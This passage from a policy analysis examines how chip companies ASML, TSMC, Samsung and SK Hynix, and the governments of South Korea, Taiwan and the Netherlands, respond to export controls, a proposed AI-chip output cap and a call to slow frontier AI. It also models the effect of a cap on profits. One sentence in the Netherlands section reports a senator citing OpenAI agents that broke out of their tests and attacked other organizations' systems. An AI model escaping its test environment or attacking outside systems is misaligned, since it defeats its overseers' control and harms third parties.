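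TSMC did not publicly campaign against the export controls. In its annual report for 2024, it said that a foundry has a limited view of who will use the chips it makes. This is a fair description of the business, though TSMC also had reason to stress it while the department was investigating. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips to the design in question. That was a large order for a Chinese company with little history in AI processors, and TSMC could have asked more questions.

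Reuters reported in April 2025 that the investigation could end in a penalty of $1 billion or more. TSMC said it was cooperating. The department doesn't appear to have announced a penalty or settlement by the end of 2025.

The case shows that a company can follow the rules as it understands them and still supply a banned customer. An output cap would be easier to enforce in this respect, because TSMC always knows how many wafers it has processed, even when it doesn't know where the chips will end up.

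### Do the companies' arguments carry weight?

ASML relies most on the argument that export controls push China to replace foreign chipmaking tools with its own faster, and some evidence supports it. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's spending on chipmaking tools rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. A Chinese company had reportedly begun making an immersion lithography machine by July, though The Vanguard USA reports that analysts doubt it can produce many.

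China wanted its own chip industry well before the US restricted ASML, so some of that industry's growth would have happened anyway. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. If he is right, continuing to sell would only delay ASML's loss. The ban on selling EUV machines to China is the best available test of whether restrictions create a rival to ASML. China has gone without the machines since 2019, and although the ban may have made Chinese engineers try harder, ASML is still the only company that sells them.

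One argument against banning sales to China is that they help pay for the research that keeps ASML ahead, so a ban could end up helping its Chinese competitors. This would be plausible for a toolmaker with thin margins and many rivals, but it is much weaker for ASML, which spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025 and returned €8.5 billion to shareholders. If ASML lost a large part of its Chinese sales, it could protect its research budget by returning less to shareholders. Samsung and SK Hynix would also find it hard to make this argument at present, because they are earning record sums from memory.

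Companies and governments both appeal to a level playing field, but they use the argument to support opposite conclusions. Fouquet's remark about economic motives implied that the controls serve American business. Critics of the MATCH Act point out that the US let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds, while telling ASML to stop selling the machines that make such chips. The bill's sponsors say they also want fair competition, since a Chinese factory that can't buy an American tool may buy a foreign one instead. The Commerce Department gave a similar reason for ending the Korean exemptions. Governments can therefore meet a demand for equal treatment by making the controls stricter for everybody.

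### What lobbying changed

Lobbying has mostly changed the timing and terms of the controls but hasn't stopped them from spreading. ASML lost the right to sell EUV machines to China in 2019 and its better immersion machines from 2023, and it may lose most of the rest in 2027. The Korean companies kept their factories running, but their indefinite exemption became an annual licence.

It is also hard to say how much ASML contributed to the concessions. American and Japanese toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron get an even larger share of their revenue from China, so they had at least as much reason to object to the MATCH Act. The Dutch government also lobbied against the bill, citing both sovereignty and trade.

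Lobbying victories may not last. In 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, with White House support, that removed a bill on AI chip sales from the annual defence package. A year later, the bill's sponsor returned with a new version, and congressional leaders cleared both it and the MATCH Act for the next package.

ASML may also find it harder to comply with every country's rules. In 2026 China adopted decrees that allow heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey another country's sanctions. If the MATCH Act passes and China enforces the decrees, ASML could have to choose which country's law to break. It would almost certainly obey the US and the Netherlands, because it depends on American technology and has its headquarters in Veldhoven. ASML would not face this conflict under a cap that China had signed.

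### An export control moves sales, and a cap removes them

The companies have obeyed export controls, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that they would accept a cap on chip supply, because export controls have cost them so little. When TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, it gave the capacity to other customers. ASML's sales to China fell while its total sales grew by more than half. Samsung and SK Hynix could invest money in South Korea that they couldn't invest in China.

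Demand from other customers could also soften the effect of the MATCH Act. aktiencheck.de's *ASML Aktie*, a stock commentary, suggests that ASML might give its Chinese customers' delivery slots to others, because it already has more orders than it can fill. This would only partly replace the lost sales, because the shortage is worst for EUV machines, and ASML can't quickly turn a production slot for an immersion machine into one for EUV. Much of the Chinese demand is also for making mainstream chips, which fewer companies elsewhere are rushing to produce. Dassen's estimate of the lost revenue may assume no replacement sales, in which case it is close to the worst outcome.

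Under an output cap, no other customer could make up for the lost accelerator sales. A cap would also affect the companies' arguments against export controls. If it covered every producer, it would largely satisfy their demand for a level playing field. Their warning about Chinese substitution would be much weaker if China accepted the cap and let inspectors into its factories. If China stayed out, the warning would be stronger than it is today, because the other countries would be holding back their own chipmakers while Huawei and SMIC expanded. The argument about research money would also be stronger, because a cap would limit sales everywhere and not just in one country.

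Samsung and SK Hynix accepted annual licences for their factories in China without much public protest. This is the closest evidence of how chipmakers respond to a limit on production itself, but both companies remained free to expand in South Korea, which they would not be under a worldwide cap.

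## What have the companies said and done about limiting output, and who would gain from a cap?

None of the four companies has offered to make less for the sake of AI safety, and all of them spent 2026 preparing to make or sell more. But Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC have each held back output for commercial reasons, and a chipmaker that sells fewer chips can earn more if prices rise enough. An output cap might therefore increase some of these chipmakers' profits, while ASML would probably lose much of its growth.

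### Plans grew through 2026

TSMC's C.C. Wei began the year worried about building too much. When an analyst asked in January whether AI was a bubble, he answered: "I'm also very nervous about it." TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) records his reason. The company was about to invest $52–56 billion in a single year, and doing so carelessly would be "a big disaster". He had spent three or four months asking cloud companies for evidence that AI was earning them money, and had checked their finances. ("They are very rich," he reported.)

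A new factory takes two to three years to build, so Wei expected this money to add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. The large additions should come in 2028 and 2029. In the meantime, TSMC is getting more wafers out of its existing factories, partly by converting lines from an older process to a newer one.

TSMC then expanded its plans. In April it decided to build more capacity for its 3-nanometre process, the generation before its newest. The company doesn't normally expand a process that has already reached its target, according to *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In July, weeks after Wei said TSMC was trying not to become a bottleneck, the company raised its 2026 budget by $8 billion at the midpoint and promised another $100 billion for Arizona, according to Morningstar (2026). In October it kept the new budget of $60–64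 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

By then TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way, Wei told analysts on a call transcribed in *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). He also said he did not want to "leave food on the table for others", a phrase that UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) gives in English. Still, TSMC's spending on factories and equipment is growing only a little faster than its revenue, from about 34% of revenue in 2025 to about 35% in 2026 on the company's own forecasts.

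In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 standard EUV machines and planned to add 30% in 2027. It was only "investigating" a further 30% for 2028. It had the same plans for its immersion machines, starting from around 130. The EUV increases would bring capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, compared with 44 shipped in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

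In October Fouquet said that two increases of 30% would not be enough. CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026) reports that ASML broke ground in September on a large site in Eindhoven, but the first phase won't be ready until 2029. Khaleej Times reports that ASML might find room for perhaps a dozen more EUV machines in 2028. ASML will also sell a faster model, due in early 2027, that processes about 13% more wafers an hour than the current one. If all 85 machines in 2027 were of that model, they could process nearly 50% more wafers than this year's 65, so counting only machines would underestimate the expansion.

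Samsung and SK Hynix have committed to supplying memory under long-term agreements. Samsung said in July that it planned to supply 60–70% of its total memory capacity under such contracts, 박 reports. It had already signed with the world's five largest data-centre customers and was negotiating with five more big buyers of memory for AI. SK Hynix had about ten agreements and was discussing more. The two companies' figures are hard to compare because Samsung gave a share of capacity and SK Hynix a number of contracts. Their American rival Micron has sixteen agreements, fourteen of which run until 2030 and guarantee it a minimum of about $100 billion in revenue.

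These contracts also lead to orders for ASML. Fouquet said in October that chipmakers had secured so many long-term commitments from customers that they expected demand to exceed supply through at least 2028. So they were building faster, and some wanted to order machines for 2029 and 2030. A government that introduced a cap in 2027 would have to deal with customers who had already reserved chips and companies that had already ordered the factories and machines to make them.

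### Fouquet's objection to directed supply

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed emergency powers to direct chip supplies during a shortage. Fouquet objected, telling the Financial Times: "If you don't have your own supply chain, then how do you intervene?" He thought Europe should build more strong companies of its own, and complained that the Commission was too tempted "to try to do the industry's job", such as by planning data centres and chip factories.

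He was milder in a LinkedIn post the same week, welcoming most of the Commission's package. Sterling reports in *ASML CEO says EU Commission should not try to direct 'strategic projects'* that the CEO objected in the post to officials steering or monitoring projects eligible for state aid. He thought companies should propose such projects themselves and wanted to avoid bureaucracy.

Officials would use the emergency powers to decide who gets scarce chips, whereas a cap would make chips scarcer. Fouquet's practical question to the Financial Times was whether Europe has anything to direct. That question has little force against a limit on EUV machines, because ASML makes them all. His complaint about officials doing the industry's job would apply to a cap, but he was talking about peacetime industrial policy and hadn't been asked about a limit governments had agreed for safety reasons.

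### Chipmakers already hold back output for their own reasons

Samsung and SK Hynix have cut output before. In 2022 people bought fewer phones and computers after the pandemic, and memory prices fell sharply. That October, SK Hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half and make less of its least profitable memory. In November, Micron said it would start about 20% fewer wafers. Samsung waited until April 2023, when its quarterly profit had fallen by 96%, and then said it would make a "meaningful" cut to memory production.

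The cuts came too late to prevent heavy losses. Samsung's chip division lost nearly 15 trillion won in 2023 and SK Hynix lost almost 8 trillion. Memory prices began to recover towards the end of that year, and both companies were making money on memory again by early 2024. Demand for AI was growing at the same time, so the cuts were only part of the reason for the recovery.

We can learn two things about a cap from this. First, memory makers know how to cut output quickly and can survive doing so, because they can start fewer wafers without closing a factory. Second, each would rather its rivals made the cuts. While SK Hynix and Micron made less, Samsung could keep producing and sell at prices that their cuts were helping to support. The companies cut output one at a time, under pressure from falling prices. They have never done so in a boom, when each cut would mean turning away a profitable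 order.

TSMC holds back more quietly, by building less capacity than its customers want. Its capital spending fell in 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT's release started a rush to buy AI chips. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* calls this a "brake" on the AI boom and blames it for the present shortage. According to the article, TSMC's caution is rational because nearly all of a foundry's costs come from building and equipping its factories, so an idle factory costs almost as much as a busy one. TSMC avoids paying for idle factories by building cautiously, but its customers lose the sales they could have made with more chips.

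The article is persuasive about TSMC's incentives but probably too critical of its decisions in 2023. Sales of phones and computers were weak, and that September TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said AI customers were short of packaging capacity, not chips. More wafer factories wouldn't have solved that problem. But TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, supported the article's broader point when he told analysts in January that "our disciplined approach to capacity planning" keeps factories full and profits high.

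Customers can't easily leave TSMC over this caution. Wei said on the same call that it takes two to three years to prepare a product for a new manufacturing process, and another one or two to reach full production. *Stratechery* argues that TSMC would take more risk only if it feared losing business to Samsung or Intel. Wei's remark in October about leaving food for others suggests that he has begun to think about that possibility.

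ASML also isn't accepting orders for 2029 and 2030 yet, because it doesn't want to sell everything to the first customers who ask and have nothing left for others. It also demands down payments that its finance chief describes as "enough to hurt" anyone who later cancels. In all these cases, the company chose the limit and could lift it when it liked, and a cap would take away that choice.

### Why the companies can't agree a limit themselves

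Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would almost certainly be breaking the law if they agreed to make a fifth less HBM, even if they did so because their leaders were convinced that AI was moving too fast. American courts treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output much as they treat price-fixing, and EU law expressly forbids agreements to "limit or control production". South Korea and Taiwan have similar rules.

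Memory makers have more reason than most to be careful about limiting output. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the US to fixing the price of DRAM and agreed to fines of $300 million and $185 million. The European Commission fined both in 2010.

The law forbids companies from agreeing to cut output, but they may watch one another and independently decide to cut, as they seem to have done in 2022 and 2023. Buyers in the US sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, alleging that they had acted together to hold back DRAM supply in 2016 and 2017. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case in 2022 because the companies' behaviour was also consistent with each following its own interests. But if companies can't discuss output with each other, they can't set a common limit or check that everyone is keeping to it.

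Governments can solve this problem by ordering the cut. In the EU, companies generally aren't liable for conduct the law requires, though they are if officials merely encouraged it. American courts have been less predictable. In 2005, buyers there sued Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices, and the companies replied that China's government had required them to. An appeals court threw out the case for that reason, but not until 2021. Chipmakers would want quicker protection, such as an American law that exempted them or a treaty that the US had joined.

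The companies' silence about output limits is therefore even harder to interpret. A chief executive who told investors that the whole industry should make fewer accelerators might prompt an antitrust complaint, so lawyers would advise against saying so.

### When making less pays more

Suppose a chipmaker plans to sell 100 units at a price of 1, and each unit costs 0.4 to make. Its profit would be 100 × (1 − 0.4) = 60. If governments cap its output at 80 units, buyers compete for them and the price rises until some buyers drop out.

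How far the price rises depends on the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases fall when the price goes up by 1%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, buyers want 80 units when the price is 0.8<sup>−1/elasticity</sup>.

- With an elasticity of 0.5, buyers don't give up easily. The price rises to about 1.56, and profit rises to 80 × (1.56 − 0.4), or about 93.
- With an elasticity of 2, many buyers drop out. The price rises only to about 1.12, and profit falls to about 57.

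The company breaks even if the price rises by 15%, which happens at an elasticity of about 1.6. It gains from the cap if the elasticity is lower and loses if it is higher.

The example assumes that supply and demand balance at a price of 1, that the company saves the full 0.4 on each unit it doesn't make, and that it keeps the whole price rise. It also assumes that no contract fixes the price, that nobody outside the cap makes the missing units, and that the agreement doesn't affect demand. The table shows what happens if we change these assumptions one at a time.

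| Case | Profit at elasticity 0.5 | Profit at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 60 | 60 |
| Cap at 80, all assumptions hold | 93 | 57 |
| Half of the cost is sunk, so the company pays it anyway | 89 | 53 |
| The company keeps only a quarter of the price rise | 59 | 50 |
| Contracts hold 65 of the 80 units at the old price | 56 | 50 |
| Producers outside the cap add 15 units | 57 | 50 |
| The agreement also reduces demand by a fifth | 48 | 48 |

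The baseline of 100 is the company's planned output, not its current output. Since all four companies are expanding, a cap at 80 might still be above what they make today.

Sunk costs alone don't change the result much, but any one of the last four changes would turn the gain into a loss. The last one matters because governments would probably combine a cap on chips with other restrictions. If the same agreement restricted the training of large models, AI companies would want fewer accelerators, as investors feared after the September 2026 slowdown call, and the price might not rise at all.

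We don't know the real elasticity. It seems low for buyers of AI chips, who kept asking for more memory while its price soared. Buyers of ordinary electronics are more sensitive to price, and Wei expected expensive memory to leave phone and PC makers with almost no growth in units sold. Elasticity tends to rise with time, as buyers write more efficient software or keep old chips running longer, so a chipmaker could gain from a cap in the first year or two and lose from it later.

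### TSMC could gain if it raised its prices

TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, close to the 60% in the example. Demand for its work is probably less elastic than demand for accelerators as a whole, because its charge is only part of what a data-centre company pays for an accelerator. Suppose it is a fifth, so that TSMC charges 1 and the buyer pays 5. With an elasticity of 2, a 20% cut in supply raises the accelerator's price by about 12%, to 5.59. The extra 0.59 is small for the buyer but more than half of TSMC's original charge. At a 60% margin, TSMC would need only 0.15 of it to earn the same gross profit as before the cut.

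Nvidia, which sells the accelerator, would want to keep all 0.59. If governments gave the quotas to chipmakers, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, TSMC would decide who got the scarce wafers and would be well placed to demand a share. But TSMC doesn't like to use such power. Huang calls its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic", and the company says it doesn't "play favorites" among customers. Wei told reporters in June that he envied memory makers' gross margins of 80% but would never impose the sudden price rises behind them, according to The Standard. Unless Wei changed his mind, much of the gain from a cap would go to Nvidia. Governments could instead take the gain by auctioning the quotas.

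TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced chips, so if making fewer would earn it more, it could cut output without anyone's agreement. It most likely hasn't because it is thinking beyond the next few years. Customers who felt exploited would pay Samsung or Intel to become real alternatives, and TSMC would lose them for good. A cap would reduce this danger, because Samsung and Intel would have quotas too. It would also let TSMC blame governments for the shortage.

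The main cost of a cap to TSMC would come from its factories. Those it is building now will open around 2028, and it will have to pay for them even if a cap stops it from filling them. In the extreme case where all of the 0.4 is sunk, a company gains from the cap only if the elasticity is below 1. TSMC could still fill some of the space with phone and laptop chips, and AI accelerators brought in only a high-teens percentage of its revenue in 2025. However, it expects them to be its largest source of growth until 2029, so a cap would restrict the business that justified much of the building.

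### Memory makers would gain less from a cap if they have sold ahead

Samsung and SK Hynix are much more willing than TSMC to charge what the market will bear. They are also the companies a cap would help most with a problem they can't solve alone, which is that nobody wants to hold back first. 박 reports that Bank of America compares the AI developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason, and memory makers faced this problem in 2022. If governments enforced a cap, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would all have to keep to their quotas, and none could take the others' customers.

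Their long-term supply agreements make this less attractive. Suppose Samsung has promised 65 of its planned 100 units at a fixed price. A cap at 80 leaves 15 units for everyone else instead of 35. Even if those 15 sold for 1.56 each, total profit would fall from 60 to about 56. Samsung would need 1.8 for each uncontracted unit to match its original profit. The price of uncontracted memory could go much higher than 1.56 if customers with contracts kept their full supply, because the rest of the market would bear the entire cut.

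The contracts are more flexible than this. SK Hynix, for example, could raise its contract prices up to their agreed ceilings. Samsung's figure covers all its memory, while a cap on accelerators would mainly affect HBM. A government order might also release the companies from some of their promises, because contracts often excuse a supplier who can't legally deliver. The terms aren't public, so we can't tell whether these contracts do. If they don't, SK Hynix could owe its customers damages.

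Competition from outside the cap is also a greater danger for the memory makers than for TSMC. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, the gain disappears once outsiders replace about 13 of the missing 20 units. If China didn't join the cap, high prices would help pay for CXMT's move into HBM, and some of CXMT's new customers might not come back when the cap ended. TSMC has more time, since SMIC can't buy EUV machines.

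Both Korean companies might still do well from a cap that took effect between contracts, covered China and left them free to sell ordinary memory. They have plenty of buyers. In July, Chey Tae-won said Anthropic had asked SK Hynix for supplies to make its own chips (King, 2026, *SK chair says Anthropic asked for supplies to make its own chips*). If AI developers compete with Nvidia for the same limited supply of HBM, memory makers can demand a higher price.

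### ASML earns most of its money from growth

ASML's position is different because chipmakers buy most of its machines to expand. Suppose they own 100 machines and would buy 20 more this year to increase capacity by 20%. If a cap limits their growth to 10%, they buy only 10, so ASML's sales fall by half even though chip output is still rising. If the cap stops growth altogether, chipmakers need new machines only to replace old ones or move to a newer process.

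Servicing and upgrading machines already in factories gives ASML some protection from a cap. This business brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 28% of revenue. If a cap halved machine sales but didn't affect this income, ASML's quarterly revenue would fall 36%, from €11.7 billion to about €7.5 billion. This is only an illustration, since a cap on accelerators wouldn't stop chipmakers from buying machines to make phone chips or ordinary memory.

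A cap could also reduce ASML's service income. That income was about €400 million above ASML's forecast that quarter, largely because customers bought upgrades that make their machines faster. A chipmaker already at its quota would have no use for those upgrades. It would still need repairs and spare parts, but ASML doesn't publish how much of the 28% comes from them.

ASML could raise its prices, and it has already agreed increases with its main customers that will take full effect from 2028. It can do this because chipmakers badly need more machines. They wouldn't under a cap on chips, so the scarcity that might make TSMC or SK Hynix richer would weaken ASML's bargaining position. The down payments would discourage some cancellations, but they cover only machines already ordered.

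The result could be quite different if governments limited EUV machines instead of chips, because ASML would then be selling the scarce product. Its gross margin was 57.5% in the third quarter, close to the 60% in the example, and its customers can't buy EUV machines from anyone else, so it might earn more from 80 machines than from 100. But it would have little use for much of the new site in Eindhoven, and it would grow less than its shareholders had expected. In October its shares traded at about 30 times the next year's expected earnings. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies told the Khaleej Times that this multiple could drop to the low 20s in an ordinary downturn.

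## Where do the companies and their governments disagree?

In public, the governments of South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands mostly agree with the companies they host about AI and chips, and all three want more of both. Whether they agree matters because only governments could sign an output cap. The companies' sharpest arguments are with Washington and Brussels.

In the table, "agreement" and "disagreement" mean that both sides have taken a public position, in words or actions. Where the company has not taken one, the cell reads "no stated position", even if its government has been clear. Production has two rows because a company can agree with its government about how much to make but disagree about where.

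| | Samsung and South Korea | SK Hynix and South Korea | ASML and the Netherlands | TSMC and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should frontier AI slow down? | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position | No stated position |
| How strictly to regulate models | No stated position | No stated position | Disagreement: ASML calls the AI Act an obstacle, the cabinet supports it | No stated position |
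| Whom to sell to | Agreement: keep the Chinese factories supplied | Agreement: the same | Agreement: both oppose the MATCH Act | No stated position |
| How much to make | Agreement: more | Agreement: more | Agreement: more | Agreement: more |
| Where to make it | Agreement: mainly at home | Agreement: mainly at home | Agreement: near Veldhoven | Disagreement: how soon new processes may go to Arizona |

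### South Korea

Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's deputy prime minister and science minister, responded to Dario Amodei's essay in a social media post on 16 September, four days after the essay appeared. He wrote that South Korea has no room to slow down, according to iNews24's *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"* (2026). He argued that countries with frontier models close to AGI could pull ahead in industry and security as well as in technology. He also wrote that slowing down has different implications for a country that is catching up than for one already in front.

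Bae included unpredictable harm from AI among the problems South Korea must prepare for. He wants safety measures to develop faster too, which he calls "speed responsibility". In the same post he promised to continue the government's projects to build Korean models, including a frontier one.

His argument is good against South Korea slowing down alone, but weaker against a slowdown led by the US and China, which would give a country behind them time to catch up. In the column *AI속도 조절론과 한국의 선택*, Ha Min-hoe (2026) finds Bae's position understandable because private AI investment in South Korea last year was less than 1% of the American total. By the same figure, the pace of South Korea's own AI developers matters little to the world compared with the output of its memory makers.

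On 1 October the National AI Strategy Committee, a government body, held a seminar about the call for a slowdown. Its standing vice-chairman, Ha Jung-woo, accepted that AI had become riskier but said the important thing was finding a way for South Korea to become a leading country (박, 2026, *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*). He wants the country to rank among the top three in AI and considers safe frontier AI essential to that.

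Kim Sung-hoon, who runs the Korean AI developer Upstage, went further. He wants South Korea to develop AI capable of improving itself before it considers slowing down, according to iNews24's *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (2026). But Amodei gave self-improving AI as one of the reasons for slowing down now. Other speakers were more worried. Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said existing legal categories could not handle frontier models, and an executive from the security company AIM Intelligence wanted South Korea to be able to test and control models independently.

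The iNews24 report quotes no one from Samsung or SK. Chey Tae-won's slogan of "speed, scale, safety" is the closest either company has come to a position, and it sounds much like Bae's. Samsung expects competition between AI developers to keep driving its sales, so it probably shares Bae's preference. But neither company has said that frontier developers should keep going at full speed, and neither would have to retract anything if the government changed its mind.

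The companies also haven't said how strict they think AI law should be. Samsung signed the voluntary 2024 commitments, but that doesn't show what it wants from a binding law. Other Korean companies have been more open, and they disagree. One unnamed industry source told 세계일보 that requirements such as permanent outside evaluators would turn the American developers' head start into an official barrier to entry. Choi Jung-ju of Konan Technology, a Korean software company, thought that if buyers insisted on independent testing, Korean companies would have to compete on testing skills more than bear a regulatory burden.

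Chipmakers have different interests from those companies. A rule that only the richest American developers could afford to follow would hurt Upstage, but SK Hynix would still sell memory for the Americans' accelerators. The Korean government has to weigh both interests, and its replies to the slowdown call have mainly been about the country's own models.

The South Korean government, Samsung and SK Hynix have worked together on exports to keep the companies' Chinese factories supplied. They might work together again if Washington asked its allies to coordinate on AI safety, as it did on chip exports. 세계일보 raises this possibility and notes that Korean companies can't easily cut their ties with the Chinese market.

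Ha Jung-woo has suggested bargaining with chips, an idea that chipmakers might like less. In July, after leaving the president's office and before taking his committee post, he told business leaders that AI was becoming like a nuclear weapon and that many countries would restrict exports of it. He said chips were the card that could give South Korea the initiative, and that the country should use them to get what it needs (세계일보's *하정우 “우리가 가야 할 길은 부가가치가 큰 AIDC*). He didn't propose withholding chips from anyone. But a government can bargain with chips only if it has some say over who receives them, and Samsung and SK Hynix are promising much of their memory to customers years ahead.

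The South Korean government and the country's chipmakers both want to make more chips, mostly in South Korea, but they have disagreed about how to do it. Chip companies wanted their researchers exempted from the 52-hour limit on the working week, but parliament left the exemption out of the industry support law it passed in January 2026. President Lee Jae-myung has also encouraged chipmakers to consider building in the south of the country, while Samsung and SK Hynix planned their largest new complexes in Yongin, near Seoul.

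### Taiwan

Taiwan's cabinet responded at a press conference on 17 September, after reporters asked whether a slowdown would hurt the industry's profits and the government's tax revenue. The spokesperson, Michelle Lee, quoted Premier Cho Jung-tai as saying that "computing power is national power" and said the government would keep watching how quickly models improve and how that affects profits, according to 聯合新聞網. She also said Taiwan would make sure that AI didn't endanger humanity. Unlike Bae, she didn't reject Amodei's proposal outright, but she didn't support it either.

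Chang Che-lun, an official at the economics ministry, added that foreign customers still badly wanted AI infrastructure. He said the government had heard this from the companies, with which it was in close contact, 聯合新聞網 reported. The government and the chip industry therefore agree about demand partly because the government gets its information from the industry, so we shouldn't count their views as two independent judgments.

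A day earlier, the science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, had called AI wiping out humanity a "false issue" as long as people uphold the principle of human autonomy, one of seven in Taiwan's AI Basic Act (聯合新聞網). That is a large condition, because Amodei worries that developers may be unable to keep control of their models, and a principle in a law doesn't make them able to. Taiwan also has few detailed rules yet. The Act took effect on 14 January 2026, and the government has given itself two years to work out how to manage the risks, according to 謝 (2026), in *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢*.

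Those rules probably won't affect TSMC's business. The digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, told legislators that Taiwan was seeking a balance between the American and European approaches. His ministry would classify the risks, and other ministries would then write rules for fields such as medicine, finance and transport, according to 聯合新聞網's *全球瘋AI 林宜敬：台灣會掌握自己的主權AI發展 「至少保持話語權」*. TSMC has not said publicly whether it agrees with this approach or with Taiwan's export controls, which have covered Huawei and SMIC since June 2025.

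The companies and their governments differ about where chips should be made. Many Taiwanese see the world's dependence on their chips as protection against a Chinese attack, and the government limits what TSMC can move abroad. Parliament amended the Statute for Industrial Innovation in 2025 so the government can block large overseas investments that would harm national security or the economy. The National Security Act also makes it a crime to take listed technologies out of Taiwan illegally, and the list includes chip processes of 14 nanometres and finer.

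Under what officials call the "N-1" rule, TSMC's factories abroad must use processes at least one generation behind its newest in Taiwan. In late 2025 a senior official at the science council described an "N-2" rule, which requires a gap of two generations. Shortly before, TSMC had told investors that it was preparing to bring 2-nanometre and newer processes to Arizona sooner because customers there wanted them.

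How much the stricter rule, N-2, would restrict TSMC depends on how officials count generations. TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025 and planned to make 3-nanometre chips in Arizona from 2027. That one-generation gap would be enough under N-1 but not under N-2. TSMC's next process in Taiwan, A16, is an improved version of the 2-nanometre one. If officials count A16 as a separate generation, the gap becomes two and N-2 would allow the Arizona production. If they don't, TSMC would have to wait for A14, the next full generation, due in 2028, before making 3-nanometre chips in Arizona.

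TSMC hasn't publicly objected to the limit, and other problems are slowing its US expansion first. In June, C.C. Wei said the goal of having at least 30% of TSMC's most advanced capacity in the US was slipping out of reach. He blamed slow environmental permits and a shortage of skilled construction workers, according to Cabili's *TSMC chief says AI chip demand will outpace supply for years*. TSMC also has its own reason to start new processes in Taiwan, where the engineers who developed them can fix early problems.

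TSMC's dispute with the Taiwanese government is fairly small and concerns how quickly the Arizona factories should be allowed to catch up with those in Taiwan. The government has not opposed the factories themselves, and President Lai Ching-te appeared beside Wei in March 2025 to support the expansion that brought TSMC's American plans to $165 billion, a total TSMC has since raised. Washington has made harder demands. In September 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggested that half of the chips the US needs from Taiwan should be made in America, and Taiwan's vice-premier refused.

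### The Netherlands

The Dutch government decides less about AI than the other two governments because the EU writes much of the law. The EU sets the duties in the AI Act and has proposed the emergency powers over chip supply. The Dutch government votes on EU laws and appoints the officials who enforce them in the Netherlands. It also issues the export licences for ASML's machines, since EU law lets a member state add its own controls. Dutch authorities make most of the decisions on immigration, building permits and the electricity grid, which all affect how fast ASML can grow.

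A researcher's resignation from Anthropic had brought AI risk into the Dutch parliament before Amodei's essay appeared. Chris Stoffer, who leads a small Protestant party, asked the cabinet about it on 10 September, and Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for the digital economy, replied on 26 October (*Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s*, 2026). In the Senate, Nicolaï asked whether the cabinet still accepted its security services' conclusion of December 2024 that AI able to take control of people was not a threat to national security for the time being (*Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)*, 2026). Nicolaï pointed to the OpenAI agents that broke out of their tests and attacked other organizations' systems in 2026.

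The cabinet set out its common position on 6 November in a national vision for AI. It wants companies and public bodies to adopt AI faster but responsibly, and Dutch AI companies to grow more easily. The announcement, Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet kiest voor AI die Nederland vooruithelpt* (2026), mentions neither the slowdown call nor ASML. It mostly names dangers that people cause with AI, such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

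The cabinet is also considering a Dutch AI safety institute. Henri Bontenbal, who leads one of the governing parties, supported the idea in September, perhaps as a joint project with Germany and France, according to Nieuws.nl's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI*. An institute could help the government recognize new risks, but the cabinet hasn't said that the institute would have the power to stop a model.

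Other European governments commented sooner, saying within days of Amodei's essay that halting AI was not an option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). The article also reports that Donald Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China, and that Chinese state media called it an American attempt at containment. Amodei had asked for a slower pace, so the European response doesn't quite address his proposal.

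ASML and the Dutch government disagree mildly about the AI Act. The cabinet says the Act helps people keep control over AI in their lives, while Fouquet says it holds companies back. When young people asked Aerdts whether dependence on American AI companies made the government less willing to regulate, she said it didn't prevent the Netherlands or the EU from doing so (Security.NL's *Staatssecretaris*). But the cabinet also wants laws that companies can follow in practice, and plans to let them try out new AI under supervision. Prime Minister Jetten also signed December's declaration in Paris alongside Fouquet, which makes the disagreement look even smaller.

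The Dutch government has also been slow to enforce the law it defends. Aerdts told parliament in 2026 that the Netherlands was in a "vacuum", because part of the Act was in force but the country had not appointed its supervisors, Security.NL reports. They were due by August 2025. Companies that find the Act too strict have therefore faced little risk from Dutch inspectors so far. Aerdts also said that not every AI system needs testing in advance.

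ASML and the Dutch cabinet both oppose the US MATCH Act, but the cabinet also wants to control Dutch export policy itself. If the bill failed, the cabinet could still refuse licences for ASML's immersion machines for its own security reasons, and ASML could then come into conflict with it.

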